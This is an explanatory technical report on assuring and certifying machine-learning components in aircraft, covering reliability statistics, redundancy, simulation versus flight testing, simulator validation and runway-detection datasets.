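The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They argue that engineers might build software this reliable but would not know it until after very extensive use.

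*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts aviation, which relies on good development practice, with the British nuclear regulator, which also wants independent evidence, including statistical tests. The usual software tests prove little about a learned component, so the case for its safety has to rely more on failure statistics, which are too weak to establish safety on their own.

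### Starting from prior evidence

A developer usually begins with some evidence, such as reviews, simulations, analyses and perhaps the good records of similar products. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor expresses an initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it using the test results.

In one simple version, the prior acts like failure-free hours the assessor has already seen. If it is equivalent to a million hours, the assessor initially gives the system a 50% chance of running another million hours without failure. A thousand hours of successful testing extend that period to 1,001,000 hours, an increase of 0.1%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

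This is sound if the prior is sound, but the prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every previous project. With no other information, n successes out of n give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. Ten successes give 92%, which leaves a lot of doubt about a system that might kill people, and few developers of learned avionics have ten comparable successes.

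Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few stated beliefs from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value", instead of a full prior. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many successes in a row are needed to support a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An ordinary analysis with a uniform prior needs 4,602. With only part of that prior specified, the conservative analysis needs 46,861 in one of their examples. With some sets of starting beliefs, no run of successes after a single failure, however long, can support the claim.

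Strong prior beliefs about safety reduce the testing needed, but they may have to be stronger than the conclusion the tests are meant to support. In a classical test, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers requires 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues report that a conservative Bayesian analysis could reduce this to 69 million, but only if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that target.

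The remaining doubt can also dominate the result. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and is sure that it is no worse than 10⁻³ if that claim is wrong. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) use this example to argue that a lower claimed rate barely helps, because almost all of the 10⁻⁵ comes from the 1% chance that somebody made a mistake in the safety argument. This suggests that a developer would gain more by checking the argument than by trying to lower the claimed rate below 10⁻⁹. The figures are illustrative and the result is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how often new aircraft will crash.

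### Two systems instead of one

With redundancy, two moderate failure rates can multiply to a very low one. If two runway detectors each fail on one approach in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one approach in a million.

Multiplying the two detectors' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. Suppose that 1% of approaches have a low sun over a wet runway, and that each detector fails on 10% of those approaches and never on any others. Each still has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the difficult approaches, both fail on 10% of 10% of 1%, or one approach in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that comes from multiplying their overall rates.

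Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one general reason separately developed programs fail together is that some inputs are hard for all of them. Two networks trained on similar images would probably share even more weaknesses.

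Assuming that redundant programs fail independently can greatly lower the calculated failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run, and a voter that rejects any single wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the failure rate could be as high as about once in 100 hours.

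Testing can reveal that programs' failures are dependent when joint failures are common, but it can't rule out dependence when they are this rare. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true figure is once in ten million. A tester could run the system for a hundred years and most likely see no joint failure, which would look like support for independence.

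### Asking less of the AI

Engineers can also design the aircraft so that the AI never needs to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check for that failure rate with 30,000 failure-free demands.

Some cockpit systems have failure limits that can already be checked in flight. The level D limit for the Collins cruise-altitude adviser is one failure in 1,000 hours. Checking it would take 3,000 failure-free hours, which a busy airliner flies in a year. But safety then depends on the pilot catching bad advice, and the pilot's reliability also needs evidence.

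Testing takes longer when the whole system has to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If the AI is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, its backup can miss only one in 10,000 of those failures. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to see the backup handle 30,000 AI failures without missing any. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

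Testers can avoid this by causing AI failures on purpose, such as by feeding the backup thousands of wrong runway positions, but they then have to assume that these failures resemble real ones. A low sun that blinds the main camera may also blind the backup's camera, and a test that changes only the AI's output would miss this shared failure. The assumption is easier to defend if the backup is simple and uses different sensors, but Bishop and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works separately from the particular system it monitors.

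### What a generalisation bound can offer

Under LM-04, EASA requests a generalisation bound, which addresses a related question using images instead of flight hours. In the earlier example, the classical bound gave a gap of 55 percentage points for a network with a VC dimension of one million trained on 10 million images.

The classical bound is so loose because it has to cover every network of that type that training could have produced, including those that memorised the training images and learned nothing useful about runways. A large network has enough weights to do this, and a bound based only on size is the same whether the network memorised or learned. Reducing the gap by a factor of ten also takes roughly a hundred times as many images. For the same network, a gap of 10⁻⁵ would require about 270 quadrillion images. EASA notes that compressing a network can help by reducing its complexity,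 and does not rule out sharper bounds in future.

A test set avoids the problem because it measures only one finished network. If that network makes no errors on 10,000 independent images, the zero-failure calculation applies with images in place of hours, and the true error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Real detectors do make errors, and with 200 errors in 10,000 images, the measured rate is 2% and the upper limit is a little over 2.2%. This estimate is useful and valid, but its main drawback, according to EASA, is that it requires a large test set on top of the training data.

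It is still an error rate per image, and the safety assessment requires one per approach. Suppose the guidance goes wrong only after ten bad images in a row. With a 2% error rate and independent errors, the chance of ten given images all being bad would be about one in 100 million billion. But consecutive images show the same runway in the same sunlight, so if one is bad, the next probably is too. In the worst case, all the errors fall in 2% of the approaches, and the detector fails throughout each of them.

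It is safer to count approaches than images. Ten thousand images from 100 approaches are closer to 100 samples than to 10,000, and 100 approaches without a failure show only that fewer than 3% go wrong. If testers have added fog and snow, they also have to correct for the changed frequency of those conditions before they calculate the bound on the failure rate.

The LM-14 check against the test set makes sense for a bound calculated from the training data. If the developer calculated the bound from the test set, checking it against the same images would add nothing, so a careful developer would need a second test set.

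### What service experience adds

A successful product accumulates flight hours much faster than any test programme. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would fly three million hours in its first year. If the AI never failed, that would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and ten such years would support a rate below 10⁻⁷. Even the 30-year fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation would fly only about 100 million hours, enough to support a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸.

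People have to fly in those aircraft before the evidence exists. In a 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues propose limiting the risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as the safety record grows. In one example, the assessor begins 92% confident that the system has no dangerous faults. After a year without a mishap, the assessor can be 95% confident of five more mishap-free years if the fleet size stays constant. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing, the same record supports that confidence for only about 17 months, because more aircraft use up the permitted hours faster.

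The starting belief would be hard to defend for a runway detector alone, since it has already made errors in testing. A developer would have to make the claim about the detector together with everything that guards against those errors.

The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count failures without recording their type, so a false alarm and a missed danger look the same. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Cockpit records may also miss failures, because a flight in which the pilot ignores a wrong suggestion and lands safely may be logged as a success.

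A software change weakens all this evidence because the hours came from running the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time. Engineers can at least see which lines changed in conventional software, but that doesn't help with a retrained network.

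New operating conditions can have the same effect on unchanged software. For example, a detector might fail on one snowy approach in 1,000 and never otherwise. At airports where one approach in 1,000 has snow, it would fail once in a million approaches. If the airline moved the aircraft to a region where snow affects one approach in five, the rate would rise to one in 5,000, and years of good service in the first region would have given little warning of the increase.

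The old record may still count as evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, and calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted as about 120 summer ones. That figure depends on the assessor being 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and on the car staying the same. An operator going from summer to winter could not make the same assumption about winter, and would have to collect most of the evidence again.

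## Which conditions are tested in simulation and which in flight?

Developers test most conditions in simulation first, then fly a much smaller number of cases, mainly to check that the simulation was right. They test dangerous or rare conditions mostly in simulators. Flight tests matter most where the physics is hard to model, as with low sunlight or water on a camera lens. Regulators have worked out this division in detail for conventional automatic landing, but engineers still have to decide much of it themselves for a camera-based network.

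### From recorded data to flight

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers record video on real approaches, run the network on it, and compare the outputs with the runway's known position. Replay uses real light and a real lens, and engineers can repeat it on every new version of the network. But the aircraft in the recording has already flown its path, so the network's output can't change that path.

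Suppose a taxiway runs parallel to the runway, on its left, and a detector mistakes it for the runway whenever the aircraft is more than 20 m left of the centreline. If the pilots who made the test recordings always stayed within 10 m of the centreline, the detector gets a perfect score. If a gust in service pushes the aircraft 25 m left, the detector guides it towards the taxiway.

A closed-loop test could find this fault, because the network's output moves a simulated aircraft and the new position determines the next image. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out that spacecraft testers often use pre-recorded data, and they argue for closed-loop tests at every stage. Most of their test sequence also suits aircraft. It starts with a simple simulation based on textbook equations,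 which is fast enough for thousands of random runs and for programs that search for failures. The next simulation is more detailed, and engineers check it against data from the real vehicle. It can reveal problems such as a control reaching the end of its travel.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests come next. They show whether outputs arrive late and how any delay affects the flight path. Engineers can then add real sensors and actuators. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, a network on the spacecraft's processor sent commands to a real control board, which drove the wheels that turn the spacecraft. A simulator calculated the resulting motion and sent it back to the network. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults or measured the wheels' force, so the test still depended on assumptions about both.

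Cameras are hard to test in simulation. Engineers can feed simulated images straight into the computer, but that leaves out the lens and the sensor. They can also point the real camera at a screen, but the screen can't reproduce direct glare because the sun is more than a million times brighter than a bright monitor.

Some tests combine real and simulated parts in other ways. In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a real quadrotor flies in a room with motion-capture cameras while its software receives simulated images of a different place. The quadrotor's motion is real, but flying into a simulated wall doesn't damage it. A test can also do the reverse, using a real camera on a robotic arm or drone that imitates the vehicle's motion. One metre in the laboratory may represent 1,000 m in space, so a positioning error of 1 cm becomes 10 m. Hobbs and colleagues use this exaggerated noise to test robustness. A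 scale model would be less useful for testing a runway detector, because the camera wouldn't view it through several kilometres of haze.

A crewed simulator adds pilots, who may misread a suggestion or take over too late. It has to run in real time, so it can simulate far fewer landings than a software-only simulation.

Flight tests combine the real camera, computer, aircraft and weather. At first, the network can run without controlling the aircraft while engineers record its outputs. This is safe, but it has the same weakness as replay. Engineers would probably not see the taxiway fault until the network's output guided the aircraft or a pilot deliberately steered off the centreline.

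### Deciding where a condition belongs

The most obvious reason to use a simulator is that some conditions are too dangerous to create in flight, such as flying two aircraft at each other to see whether the alert arrives in time. Other conditions are rare, and a flight crew could wait months for a particular kind of windshear.

Simulation can test far more landings than flight in the same time. At six landings an hour, 100 landings take about 17 hours of flying and three million take 500,000 hours. If a simulated landing takes two seconds of computing, 100 processors can run three million in about 17 hours.

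Simulated conditions are also repeatable. Engineers can run the same gust twice and change only the aircraft's weight, whereas in flight the second gust will be different.

Testing a condition in simulation requires a model of its physics. Engineers know well how an aircraft responds to a steady crosswind, but they know much less about how a raindrop spreads on a particular lens at 70 knots. A test result in simulated rain might therefore depend more on the rain model than on the network.

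Some conditions are dangerous to test in flight but also hard to simulate. Ice on the wings, for example, forms in irregular shapes that are difficult to model. A common compromise is to attach artificial ice shapes to the wings and fly in clear air. Simulators also need separate checks for such conditions. In *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014), the FAA proposed new standards for how training simulators reproduce full stalls, upsets and icing.

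The table below gives a reasonable allocation of conditions between simulation and flight. "Rule" means the text of a certification specification, such as EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), which covers automatic landing. "Guidance" means an accepted or proposed way of meeting the rules. It includes EASA's concept paper and the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), which replaced the FAA's older guidance in May and isn't legally binding. "Judgement" means the allocation is an engineering choice.

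| Condition | Simulator or laboratory | Flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure near the ground | Sudden failures at many heights and in many winds | Typically 10 to 15 landings with an engine out | Rule on what to show, guidance on the split |
| Near-collisions | Millions of encounters | A few passes with a safe height difference | Judgement |
| Windshear | Many wind profiles from an accepted model | Landings in strong steady winds | Rule and guidance, for automatic landing |
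| Icing | Lost lift and added drag | Artificial ice shapes, then natural ice | Judgement |
| Sensor faults | Frozen, biased or drifting signals | A few mild faults at a safe height | Guidance for landing signals, otherwise judgement |
| Sun glare | A sweep of sun angles to find the worst ones | The real camera at those angles | Judgement |
| Rain on a lens | Water sprayed on the real camera | Real showers | Judgement |
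| Vibration | Camera and computer on a shaking table | The complete installation | Judgement |
| Electromagnetic interference | Shielded chamber | A check with the aircraft's other equipment running | Judgement |
| Timing delays | Extra delays with the real computer in the loop | Measurement of the actual delay | Guidance for the computer tests, judgement for flight |
| Limits of the flight envelope | Synthetic data at and beyond the limits | A gradual approach by test pilots | Guidance for the data, judgement for flight |

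Older rules or standards for the aircraft or its equipment apply to several of the conditions marked "judgement". For example, manufacturers fly in natural icing and use laboratory standards for vibration and radio interference. But those tests mainly show that the equipment keeps working, and a network can give a wrong answer even when the equipment works.

Beyond EASA's examples of snow and fog, the developer has to identify the difficult conditions in which to test a network.

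Conditions also interact, so testing each one separately isn't enough. Suppose a camera shakes 20 times a second, by a tenth of a degree either way. In bright light, an exposure of one millisecond blurs the image by about a tenth of a pixel in the 512-pixel camera from the earlier example. In poor light, an exposure of 20 milliseconds could blur it by more than a pixel and a half, or about 10 m at a distance of 3 km. A shaking-table test in a brightly lit laboratory would miss the larger blur.

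### Real and synthetic test data

In its concept paper, under means of compliance (MOC) DM-07-5, EASA says that test data for safety-related uses should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. For a runway detector, that could mean images from a steep bank close to the ground, which would be too dangerous to fly just to collect images.

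The word "ideally" leaves developers some discretion. EASA doesn't set a maximum share of synthetic data or list the conditions that justify it. A developer could reasonably argue for synthetic images of a rare kind of fog, but the argument would be weaker for ordinary rain, which a test crew can easily find.

Developers should report results on real and synthetic images separately. Suppose a test set has 9,000 real images and 1,000 synthetic ones, and the detector finds the runway in 99% of the real images and 80% of the synthetic ones. The combined score is 97.1%, which looks fairly good and hides the difference. The low synthetic score might mean that the detector is bad at steep banks or that the image generator draws runways badly, and someone has to look at the failures to find out which.

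A good score on synthetic images can also be misleading. EASA requires the training and test sets to be kept separate, and putting two different images from the same generator in separate sets satisfies that rule. But both images may have the same unnaturally sharp runway edges. If the network learned to rely on those edges, it will do well on both images and worse on a real runway.

Surrogate models are the one exception to the preference for real data. A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slower, more detailed model, and its test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model because its task is to reproduce that model's answers. Engineers can similarly compare the compressed ACAS Xu networks with the original table. But agreement shows only that the approximation is good. If the detailed model underestimates drag in icing, an accurate surrogate will underestimate it too.

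### How conventional automatic landing is certified

Conventional automatic landing is the best precedent because developers have to show, with a modest number of flights, that failure is very unlikely. The FAA (1968) was already combining computer analysis with flight demonstrations.

Under EASA's current rule, the developer must show where and how the aircraft touches down across a range of conditions. The analysis must account for at least flap settings, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind, landing signal characteristics and equipment tolerances. Each simulated landing combines values of these factors, for example a heavy aircraft, a 12-knot crosswind, a radio beam that bends slightly left and a sensor that reads a little high. The program simulates the approach, records the touchdown, and starts again with new values.

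EASA's guidance gives these acceptable probabilities per landing:

| Touchdown outside the limits | All variables at their normal frequencies | One variable at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m beyond the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
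| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The right-hand column prevents good average results from hiding a weakness. If an aircraft lands badly only at its maximum weight, and few landings are that heavy, the average might still pass. The developer must also hold the weight at its maximum and vary everything else. When wind is the variable held at its worst value, EASA adjusts the permitted probability according to how often such winds occur.

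The FAA uses the same figures as the middle column. For satellite-based landing guidance, it also sets limits like those in the right-hand column for cases where a fault elsewhere in the navigation system causes an undetected error. The developer can't reduce the calculated risk by arguing that such faults are rare.

To show by counting alone that the chance of a miss is no more than 10⁻⁶, a developer needs about three million simulated landings without one. Engineers can use fewer if they fit a curve to the results. In an invented example, the average touchdown is 400 m beyond the threshold, with a standard deviation of 71 m. The 60 m limit is 4.8 standard deviations below the average, and a normal distribution puts the chance of landing short at just under one in a million. But very short landings may be more common than the curve predicts.

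The flight programme is much smaller, typically 100 landings. Because 100 good landings support only a limit of about 3% on the chance of a bad one, the flights serve mainly to validate the simulation, which then supports the much lower probability. Comparing touchdown points alone would be a weak check, because 100 landings give their standard deviation only to within about 14%. If the real standard deviation in the example were 14% higher, the chance of landing short would be about 16 times greater. The FAA therefore also expects engineers to compare recordings of the aircraft's motion with the simulation.

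The FAA and EASA both want the flights to reach the steady wind limits used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. If those winds don't occur, the regulators can accept four landings in at least 80% of the limiting wind (12 knots for the crosswind). The FAA expects the developer to have tried its best to find the full wind. EASA also wants a good match with the simulation and some performance in reserve. Crews also make deliberate errors, such as approaching 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast.

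For high airports, where thinner air makes the aircraft land faster, EASA limits how far a simulation may go beyond the flights. A developer usually makes 10 to 15 landings at one elevation and simulates the rest:

| Elevation of the flight tests | Highest airport elevation the simulation can support |
|---|---|
| Sea level | 5,500 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 7,000 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 8,000 ft |
| 9,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
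| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

The permitted gap shrinks from 5,500 ft to nothing, so simulation gets less credit as conditions become more extreme.

A developer who wants approval for automatic landing with an engine out needs separate evidence for it. If the aircraft's configuration and procedures are the same as in a normal automatic landing, 10 to 15 landings are usually enough. If they change significantly, the developer needs a new statistical analysis supported by flights. In either case, the system must handle a crosswind of at least 10 knots from each side, but the developer doesn't have to consider a second engine failure.

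When a pilot flies the landing by following guidance on a head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, the FAA normally expects a new system to be tested in at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, with pilots of varied experience. At five minutes each, 1,000 simulated landings take 83 hours. Establishing a one-in-a-million probability by counting would take three million landings, or 250,000 hours, which is too long for a crewed simulator.

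All these accuracy tests assume that the equipment is working. Developers assess malfunctions separately, with failure analysis and selected tests. The chance of an undetected malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a go-around must be no more than about one in a billion.

### What carries over to a camera

The touchdown limits carry over well to aircraft that use other sensors, because the runway's width stays the same. The models of wind, weight and aircraft motion also carry over well. The FAA allows for systems that find the path by sensing the runway's surface, lights or markings, if the developer can show that the method is feasible. However, its detailed criteria are for radio beams and satellite-based guidance.

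A simulator can generate a realistic landing beam for each landing because international standards limit how far the beam may bend or shift, and regulators accept standard models of the remaining error. Those models don't carry over to a neural network that guides a landing from images. The network's error depends on the image, including whatever surrounds the runway, and EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background. Researchers also have little shared evidence to build on. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data sets for vision-based landing, finds that earlier studies typically used proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely described their operational design domain in detail.

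A developer could build an error model by flying many approaches and comparing the network's output with an accurate satellite position. The model might work well for ordinary errors of a metre or two, but it would be much less reliable for a rare, large error, such as guiding the aircraft to a taxiway, because such an error might never appear in the measurements.

To test for rare, large errors in satellite-based guidance, the FAA's method has the developer simulate the worst errors that could go undetected and check that the aircraft can still land safely or go around. This is possible because monitors on the ground and in the aircraft should detect anything larger, so the simulated errors have a maximum size. A neural network's errors have no such maximum unless engineers add an independent monitor with a known threshold.

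Separating accuracy from malfunctions also becomes awkward. A network can put the runway in the wrong place even when every part is working as designed. If the developer counts this as inaccuracy, the limit is about one in a million landings. But if the error could go unnoticed and cause a crash, it is as dangerous as an undetected malfunction, so the limit of one in a billion seems more appropriate.

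It is also harder to predict how a neural network will perform between tested conditions. If a conventional system lands well in crosswinds of 10 and 15 knots, engineers can reasonably expect it to manage 12, because they know its control formulas. A network that lands well with the sun at 10 and 15 degrees might still fail at 12, where the light reflects off a wet roof. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues more generally that good test results may be a poor guide to performance on inputs outside the test set, because a network may have learned a coincidental pattern. The allowance for flying in 80% of the limiting wind therefore has no obvious equivalent for glare or rain.

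Another major difference is that fog degrades guidance from a camera. Radio beams pass through fog, which is why automatic landing is so useful in poor visibility. Head-up displays offer a partial precedent, since EASA lets their developers propose a fog model for simulator tests, subject to its approval. But a fog model that looks right to a pilot may still be wrong for a neural network, which can react to pixel details that people don't notice.

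The usual 100 landings would also test a camera-based network less thoroughly than a conventional landing system. For conventional systems, EASA can describe much of the variation between airports with a few ground profiles, such as a sloping runway, a hilltop, and a 6 m sea wall just before the threshold. These affect the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. What a camera sees varies between runways in many more ways. A hundred landings at five airports would test the network on only five runways, even though they would test the aircraft's control at touchdown 100 times. It would be better to use the 100 landings to validate the aircraft simulation and to test the network separately, with low approaches to many more airports.

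## How is a simulator shown to match real flight?

Engineers compare each of the simulator's models with recorded flights and rely on a model only where it matches the recordings closely enough for the intended use. This works fairly well for aircraft motion but is harder for camera images, because a neural network may react to details that nobody thought to compare.

NASA (2024) sets out a general method in NASA-STD-7009B, its standard for models and simulations that support critical decisions. The standard doesn't bind makers of civil avionics, but its definitions are useful. It defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. A simulator could therefore be valid for predicting touchdown points in a crosswind but not for testing a camera in rain. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on AI models to the accompanying handbook.

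### The models inside a simulator

A simulator for testing cockpit AI can contain six kinds of model, and each needs its own evidence:

| Model | Real data for comparison | An error that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft dynamics | Recorded responses to known control movements | The aircraft sinks too fast just above the runway |
| Atmosphere | Measured wind, gusts and visibility | Gusts build up too slowly |
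| Sensors | Camera and altimeter output on the bench and in flight | The image has no motion blur |
| Rendered images | Photographs from the same position in the same light | Every runway has fresh paint |
| Other traffic | Radar tracks of real encounters | Other aircraft never turn suddenly |
| Human behaviour | Pilots' recorded reaction times | Every pilot responds after exactly five seconds |

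Checking only the final result is risky because errors in two models may cancel. If the simulated headwind is too strong, the aircraft lands short, and if the simulated drag is too low, it lands long. The average touchdown point could then match real flight by luck, but it would stop matching when the wind changed.

Separate checks also help to locate a fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft whose controller learned in simulation to intercept another aircraft. Early flights against a real target were hard to interpret because a miss could come from either the controller or the camera system that tracked the target. The researchers then removed the camera system from the test by giving the controller a virtual target. Over six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one, the aircraft behaved much as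 it had in simulation. The controller had transferred well, so tracking became the most likely cause of the misses.

### Comparing predicted and flown responses

To check the simulated aircraft dynamics, a test pilot makes a known control movement in the real aircraft, such as a sharp pull on the stick, while instruments record the response. Engineers then give the simulator the same weight, speed, wind and control movement, and compare its response with the aircraft's.

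Comparing a simulator with real flight requires a measure of the difference between them. *Crazyflow* (2026), a drone simulator, uses the root-mean-square distance between the real and simulated positions. By this measure, its gap for one popular small drone was at least 46% smaller than that of widely used simulators. However, very different errors can produce the same figure. A simulator that is off by 5 m throughout an approach scores 5 m, and so does one that is exact for the first three quarters and off by 10 m for the last. The second is probably worse for testing a landing.

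Correlation can mislead too. If the simulated airspeed is always exactly 10 knots too high, its correlation with the real airspeed is a perfect 1.

NASA requires a record of the validation criteria but lets each project set the tolerances. One way to set a tolerance is to calculate how much an error would change the final result. In the automatic-landing example from the previous section, the chance of landing too short was just under one in a million. If the real aircraft touches down on average only 10 m earlier than the simulated one, the real chance is twice as high. With a tolerance of 10 m, a simulator that understates this risk by half would therefore pass.

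With touchdowns as scattered as in that example, 100 landings give the average only to within about 14 m, so they couldn't reliably reveal a 10 m error on their own. Engineers can detect smaller errors by simulating each landing with the wind and weight the crew recorded, which removes some of the scatter.

Engineers also have to keep some recorded flights back to test the simulator on. Suppose they adjust the simulator's drag until it matches ten recorded flights, a process NASA calls calibration. A good match with those ten flights is then only weak evidence that the simulator will match other flights, just as a network's score on its training images is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

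### Why agreement does not extend to untested conditions

NASA calls the conditions in which a simulator has matched the evidence its "domain of validation", and projects must record it. The simulator will usually still run far outside that domain, and its results there may look just as convincing.

A simulator can be accurate at one height above the ground and wrong at another. Within about a wingspan of the runway, the ground changes the airflow, which adds lift and reduces drag. *FALCON-S* (2026) is a simulator that includes this ground effect. Its developers compared it with JSBSim, an established flight-dynamics program that they report omits it. The two were consistent in the baseline comparison but diverged at a height of 1 m once the developers switched ground effect on. An engineer who validated a simulator without ground effect at 100 m and 10 m would have no warning of the error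 at 1 m. A high correlation could also hide the error, since the correlation between the two airspeeds was still 0.948 at 1 m.

The comparison also included no flight data. NASA allows engineers to compare a simulation with a more detailed simulation, but both may leave out the same thing. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) calculates a guaranteed limit on the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator. The limit applies to every state of the system, including states with no data, but it doesn't cover the simulator's own errors.

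Simulated runs sometimes end too early to show what an aircraft will do in real flight. In the interception study, each training run ended when the aircraft reached its target. In real flight the aircraft carried on past the virtual target, and in three of the six stationary engagements it visibly manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again.

European researchers have worked on the same problem for helicopters in the EU project Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS). *Preliminary guidelines for a requirements-based approach to certification by simulation for rotorcraft* covers the flight requirements for small and large helicopters and could in principle extend to tilt-rotors and electric vertical take-off aircraft. Engineers start from one certification requirement and judge how they will use the simulation, how far it has to interpolate or extrapolate, and how much confidence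 to place in the results. For example, a simulator that has matched flights in crosswinds of 10 and 20 knots interpolates to predict the response at 15 knots and extrapolates to predict it at 35.

*Rotorcraft Flight Simulation to Support Aircraft Certification*, by Rylko, van't Hoff and colleagues, presents the project's approach to credibility, which includes estimating the uncertainty in the simulated results. The aim is about as much confidence in a simulated test as in a flight test. The project's guidelines are research guidelines, and an applicant would still have to persuade the regulator.

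### From synthetic runways to real ones

Most public evidence on camera images comes from a data set called LARD. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes 14,433 training images of 32 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The test set had 2,221 more synthetic images and 103 real ones taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. A later catalogue entry, *Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD)*, lists over 17,000 synthetic images and more than 1,800 real ones.

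*YOLO-RWY* (2024) describes a runway detector trained only on LARD's synthetic images. The scores below are average precision, out of 100. This measure combines precision and recall, and is averaged over ten minimum overlaps between the predicted and true boxes, from 50% to 95%.

| Test images | Shrunk to 640 pixels | Shrunk to 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Real, ordinary cases | 61.1 | 74.4 |
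| Real, edge cases | 41.3 | 51.7 |

At 640 pixels, the network scores 15 points lower on ordinary real images than on synthetic ones. At 1,280 pixels, the same network loses only 4 points, so most of the first drop seems to have come from image size rather than unrealistic rendering. Some of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide, and shrinking them to 640 would reduce a distant runway from 60 pixels wide to 10.

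The drop on edge cases is much larger, and bigger images recover only part of it. LARD's synthetic images all show clear daylight. *YOLO-RWY* randomly altered some of them during training to imitate bad weather, blur and poor image quality, but its training included no real bad weather. The synthetic camera also sits on the aircraft's nose and faces the runway, while the real ones were usually in the cockpit, and the runway tends to appear a little lower and further right in the real images. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes to the drop, because the real and synthetic test images mostly show different runways.

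Further training raised the edge-case score from 41.3 to 57.9. The extra images included both ordinary real footage and more synthetic images, so the gain can't be attributed to the real footage alone.

Some design changes raised the score on synthetic images but lowered it on real ones. The researchers compared three methods of combining coarse and fine image features. The method with the largest synthetic gain, which a developer with only synthetic test images would have chosen, lowered the score on every real test set.

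*LARD 2.0* extends the data set to about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports from five generators: three online maps and two flight simulators. It also compares eleven detectors trained on different mixtures of these images. The detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and badly on the rest, while the one trained on all five sources had the best average. These tests used no real footage, so they measure how much the generators differ.

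A detector can transfer badly between generators and still cope with reality. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, also used X-Plane but tested on real photographs, 200 by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that were absent from the training data:

| Training images | Score by day | Score by night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, without night images | 58.6 | 15.2 |
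| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |

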